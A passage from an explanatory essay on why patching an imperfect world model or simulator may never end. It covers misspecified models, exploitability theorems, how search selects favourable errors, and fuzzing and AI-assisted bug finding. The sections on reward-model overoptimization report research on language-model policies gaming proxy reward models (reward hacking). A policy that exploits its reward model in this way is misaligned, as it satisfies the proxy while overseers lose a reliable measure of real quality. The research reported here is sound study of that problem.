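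With *p* = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, the first round needs 369 tests and the eleventh needs 1,063. A learner that uses halving on 1,024 hypotheses makes at most ten wrong proposals before its final one, so it needs at most 7,876 tests in total, regardless of the number of possible cases. The tests also give a rough measure of progress, because, as Braverman and colleagues note, a model that first fails after *n* random tests probably has an error rate around 1/*n*.

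However, the guarantee covers only cases drawn in the same way as the tests. A model of the lock with the wrong code makes two errors, one about that code and one about the true one. If the tests draw codes at random, its error rate is 0.2 percent, well within the tolerance, and it passes the first 369 tests almost half the time. But the planner will always choose the wrong code, because that is the only code that opens the lock in the model. The Wall model's normal error on held-out data was misleading in the same way.

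### When no hypothesis is right

Halving assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. When it is, the problem is called realizable, meaning that some setting of the model reproduces the truth exactly. If no setting does, the model is misspecified, and corrections can eventually eliminate every hypothesis.

Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, show what a learner can still achieve. No finite limit on total mistakes holds in general, so they compare the learner with the best single hypothesis in the set, chosen with hindsight. The learner's extra mistakes are its regret. With a finite set H and *T* rounds, their method keeps the average regret to at most

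√(½ · ln|H| · T).

They also prove that no method can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than the square root of the product of the Littlestone dimension and *T*. The table shows the upper limit for 1,024 hypotheses when the best one is wrong 5 percent of the time.

| Rounds | Mistakes by the best hypothesis | Extra mistakes, at most | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 186 | 686 |
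| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,862 | 51,862 |

The learner makes more mistakes than the best hypothesis, but the gap shrinks from 1.9 percent of rounds to 0.2 percent. The total number of mistakes still grows, so a patching loop that responded to every mistake would never end.

Even the square-root limit on regret requires the right answer in each round to be independent of the learner's partly random prediction. Ben-David and colleagues show why with an argument by Thomas Cover. Suppose the only two hypotheses are "always yes" and "always no", and the environment always gives the opposite of the learner's prediction. The learner is wrong in every round, while the better hypothesis is wrong in at most half. Searching a finished model for errors can have the same effect, even though reality never changes. If half of all plans work, someone who looks for errors in both directions can find a counterexample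 to either hypothesis. The limit therefore doesn't apply when an opponent picks the test after seeing the model's predictions.

Random errors in the truth check do much less harm. Suppose one of the 1,024 hypotheses is right, but each trial has up to a 25 percent chance of giving the wrong result. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the learner can keep its real mistakes to an average of at most

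ln 1,024 / (1 − 2√(0.25 × 0.75)) ≈ 52,

however many rounds there are. The noise averages out, whereas the errors of a misspecified model don't.

False counterexamples add more rounds of correction if an adversary chooses them. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026) studies a learner that must find the correct ranking of *n* items and can propose only complete rankings. If up to *k* of the counterexamples can be false, the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n* + *nk*, so each additional false counterexample can add a number of rounds proportional to *n*.

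A learner can also respond to misspecification by enlarging its set of hypotheses. *Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) does this for computer programs. One example program takes two whole numbers and keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. It finishes if both numbers are positive, but can run forever otherwise. The learner uses a small decision tree to sort the program's states into groups that behave alike, and a solver checks the result for every possible state. If the solver finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to its data and tries again. If no tree of the current size fits the data, the learner adds another layer of branches. Because the solver's answers are exact, a failure to fit the data means the tree is too small. With a real robot, the failure could also come from a faulty trial.

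## Whether the truth lies within what the model can express

When no small decision tree fitted a program, Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer's learner could move to a larger one. Most simulators can't grow by themselves like this. Engineers fix the simulator's form and then adjust its settings, and the form may leave out something real. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, give the example of a firm that estimates demand for its product but leaves out its competitors' prices. The firm's model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of it is right, however much sales data the firm collects.

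When the model can express the truth (the realizable case), each correction rules out wrong candidates but never the true one, so nobody has to undo a correct patch. Fixing one error can bring back another when the truth lies outside what the model can express (the misspecified case).

### One friction coefficient for two floors

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building where the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.3 on tile and 0.6 on carpet. Its simulator has only one μ for the whole building. Anything that slides to a stop from speed *v* travels a distance of

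s = v²/(2μg),

where *g* is 9.81 m/s². From 2 metres per second, that is 68 cm on tile and 34 cm on carpet. The robot has to brake before a staircase on the tiled floor, which takes grip, and to shove parcels across the carpet, which takes sliding.

1. The simulator starts with μ = 0.6. The planner brakes 40 cm before the stairs, because the simulator predicts a stop after 34 cm. The real robot slides 68 cm and goes over the edge.
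2. The engineers measure 0.3 on the tile and enter it. The planner now shoves a parcel towards a shelf 68 cm away on the carpet, and the parcel stops halfway.
3. The engineers measure 0.6 on the carpet and enter it. This brings back the first exploit.

The loop never ends, even though every measurement is accurate and every patch removes the exploit that prompted it. No single μ fits both floors, because any value above 0.3 overestimates braking on tile and any value below 0.6 overestimates sliding on carpet. The best compromise is 0.4, which predicts 51 cm on both floors and is wrong by 17 cm on each. A loop with a single μ can therefore end only if the tolerance is at least 17 cm.

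Adding a variable for the surface ends the loop. Suppose the simulator has separate friction coefficients for tile and carpet, both starting at 0.45. After the first braking failure, a patch lowers the tile coefficient to 0.3. After the first sliding failure, another raises the carpet coefficient to 0.6. Neither patch changes the other coefficient, so the loop stops after two patches. It would start again if someone spilled water on the tiles, because the simulator has no variable for wetness.

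The engineers could also keep the single μ and set it to the average of all their measurements. Suppose the planner always tries the plan that the simulator overrates most. When μ is above 0.4, that plan is braking on tile, which adds a measurement of 0.3. When μ is below 0.4, it is sliding on carpet, which adds a measurement of 0.6. The average settles at 0.4, with two failures on tile for every failure on carpet, and the failures continue forever. Someone who watched only the coefficient would see it stop changing and might think the loop had ended. Esponda and colleagues prove that a learner with a misspecified model may never settle on an action, even though the share of time it spends on each action settles. In some of their examples, the shares keep changing too.

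### Where the earlier cases fall

In both of the loops that provably stop, the model can express the truth. The five-route table has one number for each route, and abstraction refinement on a finite program can keep splitting blocks until the abstract model is identical to the program. The refinement loop that would otherwise have run forever could add only statements about fixed numbers. It stopped once someone supplied *x* = *y*, much as adding a second coefficient stops the friction loop.

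Several simulators could not match the true physics exactly at any setting. Changing the time step cannot make the Euler method exact, or give the hide-and-seek engine the backward push that would stop box surfing. The self-model of Bongard and Lipson's robot could not describe every detail of slippage. In such cases, adjusting the settings can at best reduce the error, and removing it requires changing the form of the model.

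KataGo is harder to classify because nobody knows whether any setting of its network would evaluate every position on a full board correctly. But its patches mostly didn't undo each other, since later versions kept beating the earlier adversaries. The problem was that each patch covered very little, which can also happen in a realizable problem such as the lock, when the learner may propose only one code at a time.

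An exploit that returns after a correct patch is a sign that the model may lack a variable. It isn't proof, because the training method can also make a neural network lose earlier corrections.

### A seller who keeps changing the price

In economics, *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) describes a cycle like the one on the two floors. A seller assumes that customers are equally sensitive to price changes at every price, but they are less sensitive at low prices and more sensitive at high ones. When the price is low, the seller concludes that customers hardly care about price changes and raises it. The seller then finds that customers care a lot at the high price, and lowers it again.

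*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) adds a middle price. The seller considers two models, both wrong. The table shows average profit on a simplified scale, and the seller observes profit with random noise.

| Price | Profit in model A | Profit in model B | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

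A seller who believes model A charges the high price. The true profit of −1.3 is 2.3 from A's prediction and 1.7 from B's, so the evidence gradually favours B. A seller who believes B charges the low price, where the evidence favours A. At the middle price, both models predict the same profit, so the seller learns nothing about which is better.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an impatient seller eventually stays at the middle price. A patient seller values the information from the other two prices and switches between them forever. The middle price is the best of the three, so the patient seller loses an extra 1.0 every period by experimenting. The experiments would soon pay off if one of the models were right, but here they never do.

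Fudenberg and colleagues argue that the seller could notice the cycle without having to reject either model, because with random noise any sequence of profits is possible under both. They also suggest reading their result as a prediction of what happens until the seller runs a test and gives up on the models. The robot's engineers would notice the problem sooner, because two precise measurements of 0.3 and 0.6 can't both fit a single coefficient.

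Misspecification doesn't always produce a cycle. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that beliefs settle if the same model is the closest to the truth for every action. Suppose the simulator allows only μ = 0.3 or 0.6, and the real floors are wood, with μ = 0.32, and linoleum, with μ = 0.35. The lower setting fits both floors better, so the engineers would keep it. The simulator would still overestimate slide distances by up to 10 cm, so the loop ends only if the engineers tolerate that error.

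Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, characterize the actions such a learner can settle on in the long run. Such an action must be the best choice under the models that best fit the results of taking it. With a single friction coefficient, neither plan meets this condition. For example, braking late on tile produces friction measurements of 0.3, and with μ = 0.3 the planner no longer brakes late.

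### Good plans from a model that stays wrong

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a patching loop in which no available model is right. Each round has three steps:

1. Collect new data from the real system. Half comes from running the current policy and half from a fixed exploration method, such as watching an expert.
2. Fit the best available model to all the data collected so far.
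3. Find a good policy in that model, and repeat.

Engineers already worked in a similar way, but often used the expert only in the first round. Ross and Bagnell use equal amounts of exploration data and data from the policy itself. Otherwise the policy's data would greatly outnumber the exploration data, and the model could fail to capture how better policies behave.

They prove a limit on the total cost J of the best policy found in N rounds, compared with any other policy π′:

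J(best) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c·H·(ε_model + ε_regret).

Here ε_plan is how far the planner falls short of the best policy in each model, on average. The factor *c* is large if π′ often visits situations that the exploration data rarely cover. ε_regret measures how much worse the successive models predicted the data than the best single model would have, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. ε_model is the error of that best single model, which is zero if the problem is realizable. If the problem is misspecified, more rounds cannot remove this error.

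H converts errors in prediction into errors in cost. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1,

H = γ/(1 − γ)²,

where the discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. A planner with γ = 0.9 effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) = 10 steps ahead, and H is 90. With *c* = 2 and ε_model = 0.01, the remaining model error can add up to 1.8 to a total cost that can't exceed 10. With γ = 0.99, the same error gives a limit of 198 on a total that can't exceed 100, so the guarantee is useless.

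Ross and Bagnell conclude that the loop either finds good policies or shows that no model in the family fits the data well, in which case the engineers need a better family. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or one chosen from it at random. It covers the last policy only if the policies converge, which they may not, so the last policy in the friction loop could send the robot down the stairs.

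In one hovering task on a simulated helicopter, the controls took effect with a delay that the method's linear models could not represent. The method still learned to hover well with all three kinds of exploration data, whereas fitting a model a single time worked with only one of them. The version that used the expert only in the first round improved at first and then levelled off. A misspecified model can therefore support good control, even though the loop never makes the model correct.

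### Errors that vary smoothly

In an intermediate case, no setting makes the model exact, but engineers can correct it point by point. Suppose each plan is a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, and so a point in a *d*-dimensional unit cube. Let the distance between two plans be their largest difference in any one number, and suppose the model's error changes by at most L per unit of distance. After each failed plan, the engineers record the error, and they correct each later prediction by subtracting the error recorded at the nearest failed plan.

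Within a distance of r = ε/L from a recorded plan, the remaining error is at most ε. Any new exploit larger than the tolerance must therefore lie more than *r* from every earlier patch. To count how many such plans can fit, draw a small cube with sides of length *r* around each of them. The small cubes don't overlap, and they all fit inside a cube with sides of length 1 + r. Comparing volumes gives

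number of patches ≤ (1 + r)ᵈ/rᵈ = (1/r + 1)ᵈ.

| Numbers in a plan | Limit for r = 0.1 | Limit for r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 441 |
| 6 | 1.8 million | 86 million |
| 50 | about 10⁵² | about 10⁶⁶ |

The loop always ends, but the limit has no practical use with 50 numbers, as in a plan of 25 moves in two dimensions. Halving the tolerance multiplies the limit by 3.6 in two dimensions and by 48 in six.

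The actual number can be much smaller, because a planner doesn't test plans all over the cube. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) analyses the search for the highest point of a function whose steepness has a known limit. In its analysis, points are ε/L apart near the top and further apart where the function is clearly lower, so a problem with few near-best points needs fewer tests.

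Many exploits also break the smoothness assumption. A gripper that is a millimetre out of place may miss the object, and if the model predicts a successful grasp, its error jumps at that point. L is then infinite, *r* is zero and the limit no longer applies. The near-misses that Liu, Bai and colleagues collected for their robot were errors of this kind.

### Why almost any imperfect model is exploitable

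A smaller error doesn't guarantee that a model ranks policies correctly. According to the main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, on any set of policies that contains an open subset, a model puts at least one pair in the wrong order unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or unless the model or reality gives every policy the same value. A model that misorders a pair is exploitable in the paper's sense.

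A policy here assigns a probability to every action in every situation. The set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and all the policies whose probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. For example, if that policy turns left at a certain corner with probability 0.7, the set must also include policies that turn left there with probability 0.69 and 0.71. The same applies to every other situation.

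The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy most increase its true value and its predicted value. If these directions differ anywhere in the open subset, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form an exploitable pair. If the directions agree throughout the subset, the model must rank all policies correctly, because both values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities and agreement in one small region therefore extends everywhere.

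Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic.

The result doesn't cover finite sets of policies. The paper describes a task with three policies. The first earns a reward at every step, the second never does, and the third earns one only in some situations. Every model ranks these three correctly, however badly it predicts what happens next. It is still an open question what makes a finite set safe in general.

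The theorem also doesn't show that exploits are large or that a planner will find them. The two policies in the proof may be almost identical and differ in value by a tiny amount. Both may rank far below the policy that the planner returns. In two examples with a possible total reward of 10, the paper calculates the largest tolerance at which each model is still exploitable. This was 4.35 for a model with a maximum error of 0.64 in its probabilities and 0.66 for one with a maximum error of 0.81, so a less accurate model can be less exploitable.

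### A safe horizon

With a tolerance, the same paper can offer a guarantee. Let δ be the largest error that the model makes in the probability of any outcome, for any situation and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no pair of policies is exploitable by more than ε as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the safe horizon is (1.1 + √(0.81 + 400))/2 ≈ 10.6 steps.

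| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 | 101 |
| 0.00001 | 100.6 | 317 |

Looking ten times as far ahead takes a model roughly a hundred times as accurate.

A version of the paper's example shows why the limit can't be higher. A robot earns 1 per step while it stays on a ledge, and it can keep to the left or the right. In the model, it never falls on the left and falls with probability 0.001 per step on the right. In reality, the risks are swapped. With an effective horizon of *h*, a robot that never falls collects *h* in total, and a robot that can fall collects *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ) on average. At the safe horizon, these totals are about 10.56 and 10.46. Keeping left is therefore better by 0.1 in the model and worse by 0.1 in reality, and 0.1 is exactly the tolerance. With any longer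 horizon, both gaps exceed it.

Unlike a failed search for exploits, this guarantee holds for every planner, however long it searches. But δ is hard to know because it is the error in the worst situation, while people measure the average error on held-out data. If a maze model has one faulty wall that the agent can always walk through, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, barely more than one step. The result also assumes finitely many situations and actions.

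### A model inside the world it describes

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that misspecification is unavoidable for an agent acting in the real world. The agent is part of the world, so a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent. That model would be as big as the whole agent, so it couldn't fit inside the agent along with a model of everything else. The truth is therefore never among the possibilities the agent considers.

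If the truth lies outside what a learner can express, its beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possibilities, 60 percent heads and 40 percent heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, one side is typically ahead by about 100, which makes the learner almost certain of one of the two wrong answers. But over a long enough series of tosses, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the learner keeps moving from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other.

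The world can also react to the model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine mapping a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently, so no map can be right. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes a related point about AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI itself isn't computable, so if its environment contains another AIXI, the true environment isn't among those it considers, and guarantees that assume otherwise no longer apply.

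Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent might still know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the world. Its description of the world would then be true, but it could work out the consequences only roughly. KataGo is a small example, since it has the exact rules of Go but its network makes mistakes.

Their argument rules out an exact model of everything, but most engineers need a model of something much smaller. A computer can hold an exact description of a traffic light or a processor's logic, but not of a city street, where the model also has to predict the people who react to the system.

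### Being right only about what matters

A model may not have to be complete to be safe. A household robot's model can get the colour of the wallpaper wrong without endangering anyone. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise. Planners often calculate the value of a situation by adding the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the situations that may follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every pairing of a policy with a value function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that a family of models too simple to reproduce the whole environment may still be good enough if planning involves only certain policies and value functions.

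In the friction example, if the robot only drives on tile, μ = 0.3 is exactly right for every plan it can make. If it also drives on carpet but the only danger is the staircase, 0.3 is still safe on both floors. The simulator then underestimates the grip on carpet, so the robot brakes earlier than it needs to and never too late. Like the abstract models in software verification, the simulator may predict dangers that aren't real, but it doesn't miss real ones.

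But suppose a parcel on the carpet also has to slide clear of a fire door. With μ = 0.3, the simulator overestimates how far the parcel slides, so the real parcel may block the door. Overestimating and underestimating the slide are now both dangerous, and no single coefficient is safe. Judging whether the model is good enough therefore requires a complete list of the possible harms and knowing which direction of error is dangerous for each.

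Grimm and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models remain acceptable, until only the exact model is left, or none if the family doesn't contain it. They also estimate how fast this happens. With 100 situations and four actions, a model of what happens next has 39,600 free parameters. If the model has to be right for four independent policies and ten independent value functions, up to 36,000 of those parameters can still vary, but none can if there are 100 independent value functions.

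Considering only safety doesn't necessarily keep the number of value functions small. For example, to calculate the chance that the robot falls down the stairs within the next ten steps, the planner needs the chance of a fall within nine steps from each situation that may come next, then within eight, and so on. Each number of steps gives a separate value function, and these functions generally differ between policies. A planner that considers more policies therefore needs a model that is right about more things, even if falling is the only harm anyone cares about.

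DeepMind's MuZero, which learned board games and Atari video games, provides an experimental test. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and MuZero's own choice of moves, but doesn't have to reproduce what happens next. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that this model struggles to evaluate policies it hasn't seen, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. MuZero does well partly because its search favours moves its policy already prefers, where the model is more accurate. A planner without that preference would reach more of the situations where the model is wrong.

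## How search strength and the breadth of each patch set the pace

A patching loop that is guaranteed to end can still take too long to be useful. Its pace depends mainly on how hard the planner searches and how many exploits each patch removes. The table compares loops from the earlier cases.

| Loop | What the planner searched | Measure of search strength | What one patch covered | Rounds | Did it stop? |
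|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five routes | Five routes | All of them, every time | One route | 3 | Yes, with one route still underrated |
| Ofria's digital organisms | Mutant programs | Not recorded | First the familiar test numbers, later the whole gap between test and population | 2 | Yes, as far as anyone recorded |
| Hide-and-seek | Strategies for two teams | Games played | One trick by the other team | 6 phases | No, the run ended |
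| KataGo experiment | Go-playing adversaries | GPU-days | Little beyond the attacks in training | 9 | No, the compute ran out |
| Liu and colleagues' robot | Policies inside a video model | Hours of training | Misses like those on record | 2 | No, the researchers finished |
| Wall planner | Plans of 25 actions | Iterations of 300 samples | Most exploits at once | 1 | Nearly, with an adversarial rate of 5% |
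| Fujitsu processor | Every run of the abstract model | Exhaustive | At least one block | 3 | Yes, with a real bug |
| Program with *x* and *y* | Every run of the abstract model | Exhaustive | Runs of one length | No limit | Never, without *x* = *y* |
| One friction coefficient | Braking and sliding plans | All of them, every time | One floor, at the other's expense | No limit | Never |

Budgets explain several of the round counts, so those counts don't indicate how many exploits there were. The patches are why two of the loops never end. In both, the search finds an exploit every time, and a faster search would only find the next one sooner. On Wall, by contrast, one corrected set of labels removed most of the exploits.

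### How search selects favourable errors

Suppose a planner compares equally good plans using a model whose errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the largest favourable error. On average, that error is about 1.5 with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, so the error grows only because the planner chooses from more candidates.

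A short argument shows how slowly this grows. Let E be the expected largest error among *n* candidates. For any positive number *t*,

e^(tE) ≤ n·e^(t²/2), and therefore E ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), which gives E ≤ √(2 ln n). For 1,000 candidates, this bound is 3.7, slightly above the true value of 3.2. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same argument in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to bound how much a language model can gain from training on human preferences.

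Real plans also differ in quality. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, half of the chosen plan's predicted advantage is real and half is error. The plan chosen from 1,000 candidates then has a predicted value of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3. A larger search returns plans that are more overrated but still better, so errors of this kind can't explain why plans on Wall got worse with more search.

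A simulator can have rare but large errors. For example, one plan in 10,000 might trigger a bug that gives it a predicted value of 10 when it is worth 0.

| Candidates | Average largest error | True value of the chosen plan, without the bug | With the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 3.10 | 0.00 |

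A search of 100 candidates almost never finds the bug, while a search of 100,000 almost always does. If a patch removed nine-tenths of the faulty plans, the planner could examine ten times as many candidates at the same risk, so a tenfold increase in computing power would return the risk to its level before the patch.

### Retraining a reward model after every round

Researchers have measured such curves in detail for language models. A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Its errors lead to reward hacking rather than exploits in the strict sense, but selection favours them in the same way it favours simulator errors.

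Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its judgements and searched for answers that the proxies scored highly. One method picked the best of *n* answers, and the other was reinforcement learning. They measured search strength by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The true gain R followed

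R(d) = d(α − βd) for the best of *n*, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Both curves rise and then fall. With the best of *n*, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted their data about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

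More data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. With *p* = 1 percent and enough search, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ. A million comparisons raise the limit only to 4.5σ. The formula contains *p* and M only as a product, so comparisons that apply to ten times as many questions are worth as much as ten times as many comparisons. That is a precise version of the advantage of broad patches.

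In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, the predicted growth with data accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. However, the proof assumes that someone chooses the comparisons before the search begins, whereas a patching loop draws them from the answers the search produced.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such a loop. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.) Each of their four rounds had three steps:

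1. The latest policy, a small language model, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model of 7 billion parameters picked the better one.
2. The researchers trained a new proxy on these judgements.
3. They trained a policy against the new proxy for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the true score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and fell below zero. When the researchers restarted each round from the original policy, the true score stayed positive in the fourth round even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and true scores narrowed with each round. Most versions gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version the researchers tried.

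Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but by round four it also gave the proxy four times as much data. The extra data can't be the whole explanation, because versions that kept the amount constant also did much better than the first round. Fresh comparisons therefore seem to help because they cover the latest policy's answers.

Restarting from the original policy was the safest choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. So a loop can repair its model and still fail if the planner keeps behavior it learned from the old model.

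Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and true scores. In every round, the two diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the answers in the training data. The patches therefore increased the amount of search needed to exploit the proxy, but a stronger search could still exploit it. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the remaining overoptimization would eventually disappear.

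### The rising cost of the next bug

Software testers have counted discoveries for much longer. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. By 2020, Google had run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines for several years and found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs. A fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, so each additional bug might require doubling their number.

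Suppose one input in 10 triggers the first bug, one in 100 the second, one in 1,000 the third, and so on. A thousand inputs will probably reveal three bugs. Trying ten thousand in the same time will reveal those three ten times as fast, but it will reveal only one more.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines run for a month without finding anything. Google then uses a hundred times as many machines, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. The first month therefore showed only that the remaining bugs were too rare for 25,000 machines to find in that time. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with twice as many machines as Google's larger fleet would have at most about a 15 percent chance of finding another critical bug within a month, and that an attacker with a hundred times as many as that fleet would find at most five.

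The experiments simulated extra machines by rescaling the recorded times, so that a bug found after eight minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on eight. This assumes that machines share their discoveries without overhead, which makes the estimates optimistic. The rescaling also keeps the fuzzer the same, so the rule doesn't predict what a different kind of search would find.

If exploits in a world model followed the same rule, broad patches would save a lot of search time. Suppose the first exploit takes 2 hours to find and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Finding and patching the first ten one at a time takes 2,046 hours. If each patch also removes the next four exploits, the planner has to find only the first and the sixth, which takes 2 + 64 = 66 hours. In both cases, the next exploit is the eleventh, which still takes 2,048 hours to find.

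### Whether old code runs out of flaws

Bugs can survive in a program for a long time even when a fuzzer tests it continuously. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) traced bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, back to the changes that introduced them. The median bug had been in the code for 324 days, and 41 percent had been there for more than a year. A fuzzer's failure to find bugs at first is therefore weak evidence that the code is good.

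Longer records don't clearly show the supply of flaws running out. According to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), Rescorla found that discoveries of security flaws in two web servers, Apache and IIS, followed a roughly straight line over time. He concluded that finding and fixing flaws might not improve security much. *Vulnerability Abundance* acknowledges that mature programs improve, but says new code keeps adding flaws.

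If new releases keep adding flaws, the number of flaws can stay steady indefinitely even as developers fix them. Suppose each release adds 20 flaws, and between releases the developers find and fix a tenth of those present. The number then settles at 200, because a tenth of 200 is 20. If a better tool finds half of them each time, it settles at 40. Stronger search lowers the number, but the work never ends while the program keeps changing. The same is true of a simulator that engineers keep extending with new objects and materials.

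Some researchers think that even unchanged software has no practical limit on its undiscovered flaws. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) approaches the question through the theory of Turing machines, and *Vulnerability Abundance* quotes Spring and Illari's conclusion that undiscovered flaws may be "essentially unlimited in practice". Their argument relies partly on the halting problem, which also rules out a refinement procedure that works for every program. But a limit on methods that must handle every program doesn't show that any particular program has endless flaws, and a model checker can prove some programs correct, such as a traffic-light controller.

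Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, takes the opposite view in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026), writing, "The defects are finite." Mozilla argues that Firefox's complexity is limited because people designed it in modules so that they could reason about it. It adds that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand.

The two views are partly about different things. A program of fixed length has finitely many lines to correct, but infinitely many inputs may trigger the same faulty line. Someone who blocks inputs one by one may never finish, even if the program has only one mistake.

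### When a stronger searcher arrives

In 2026, AI models gave software developers a much stronger way to search for bugs. Firefox had already been through years of fuzzing and expert review, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped find 22 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in version 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in version 150. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had helped find another 81 serious flaws, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026).

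These numbers don't come from a controlled comparison. The searches may have differed in length and in the parts of the browser they covered, and some of the 81 flaws may be in code that Mozilla added after April. Published counts can also be misleading. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that Mozilla used to group internally discovered memory bugs into one public entry and now lists each separately, which raises the count even if the number of bugs stays the same.

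The effect is clearer in a smaller project, radare2, which has over a million lines of code. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), its maintainer, pancake, describes having fixed everything that an OpenAI tool had found earlier in the year. In October, Anthropic's scanner, which uses Mythos, sent 372 more reports, and pancake found no false alarms among them, so fixing everything the first tool found had still left bugs that the second could find.

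A new search tool can find bugs that an existing one misses without being stronger in every way. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that check new changes to V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. From April to September 2026, a fuzzer called Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and an AI system called BigSleep found 45, but only 25 percent of the reported bugs overlapped. That figure is probably too low, since developers may fix a bug that one tool reports before the other can find it. In separate experiments, Groß put the overlap at about 60 percent. Even with that much overlap, when one tool finds no more bugs, many remain for the other to find.

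Once search takes little effort, repair can become the bottleneck. A ProPublica investigation on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page reports that in April 2026, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and found even more in the first half of May. Microsoft could not fix bugs as fast as Mythos found them. In the KataGo experiment, search was the bottleneck because attacks took far more compute than defences.

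### Two estimates and their limits

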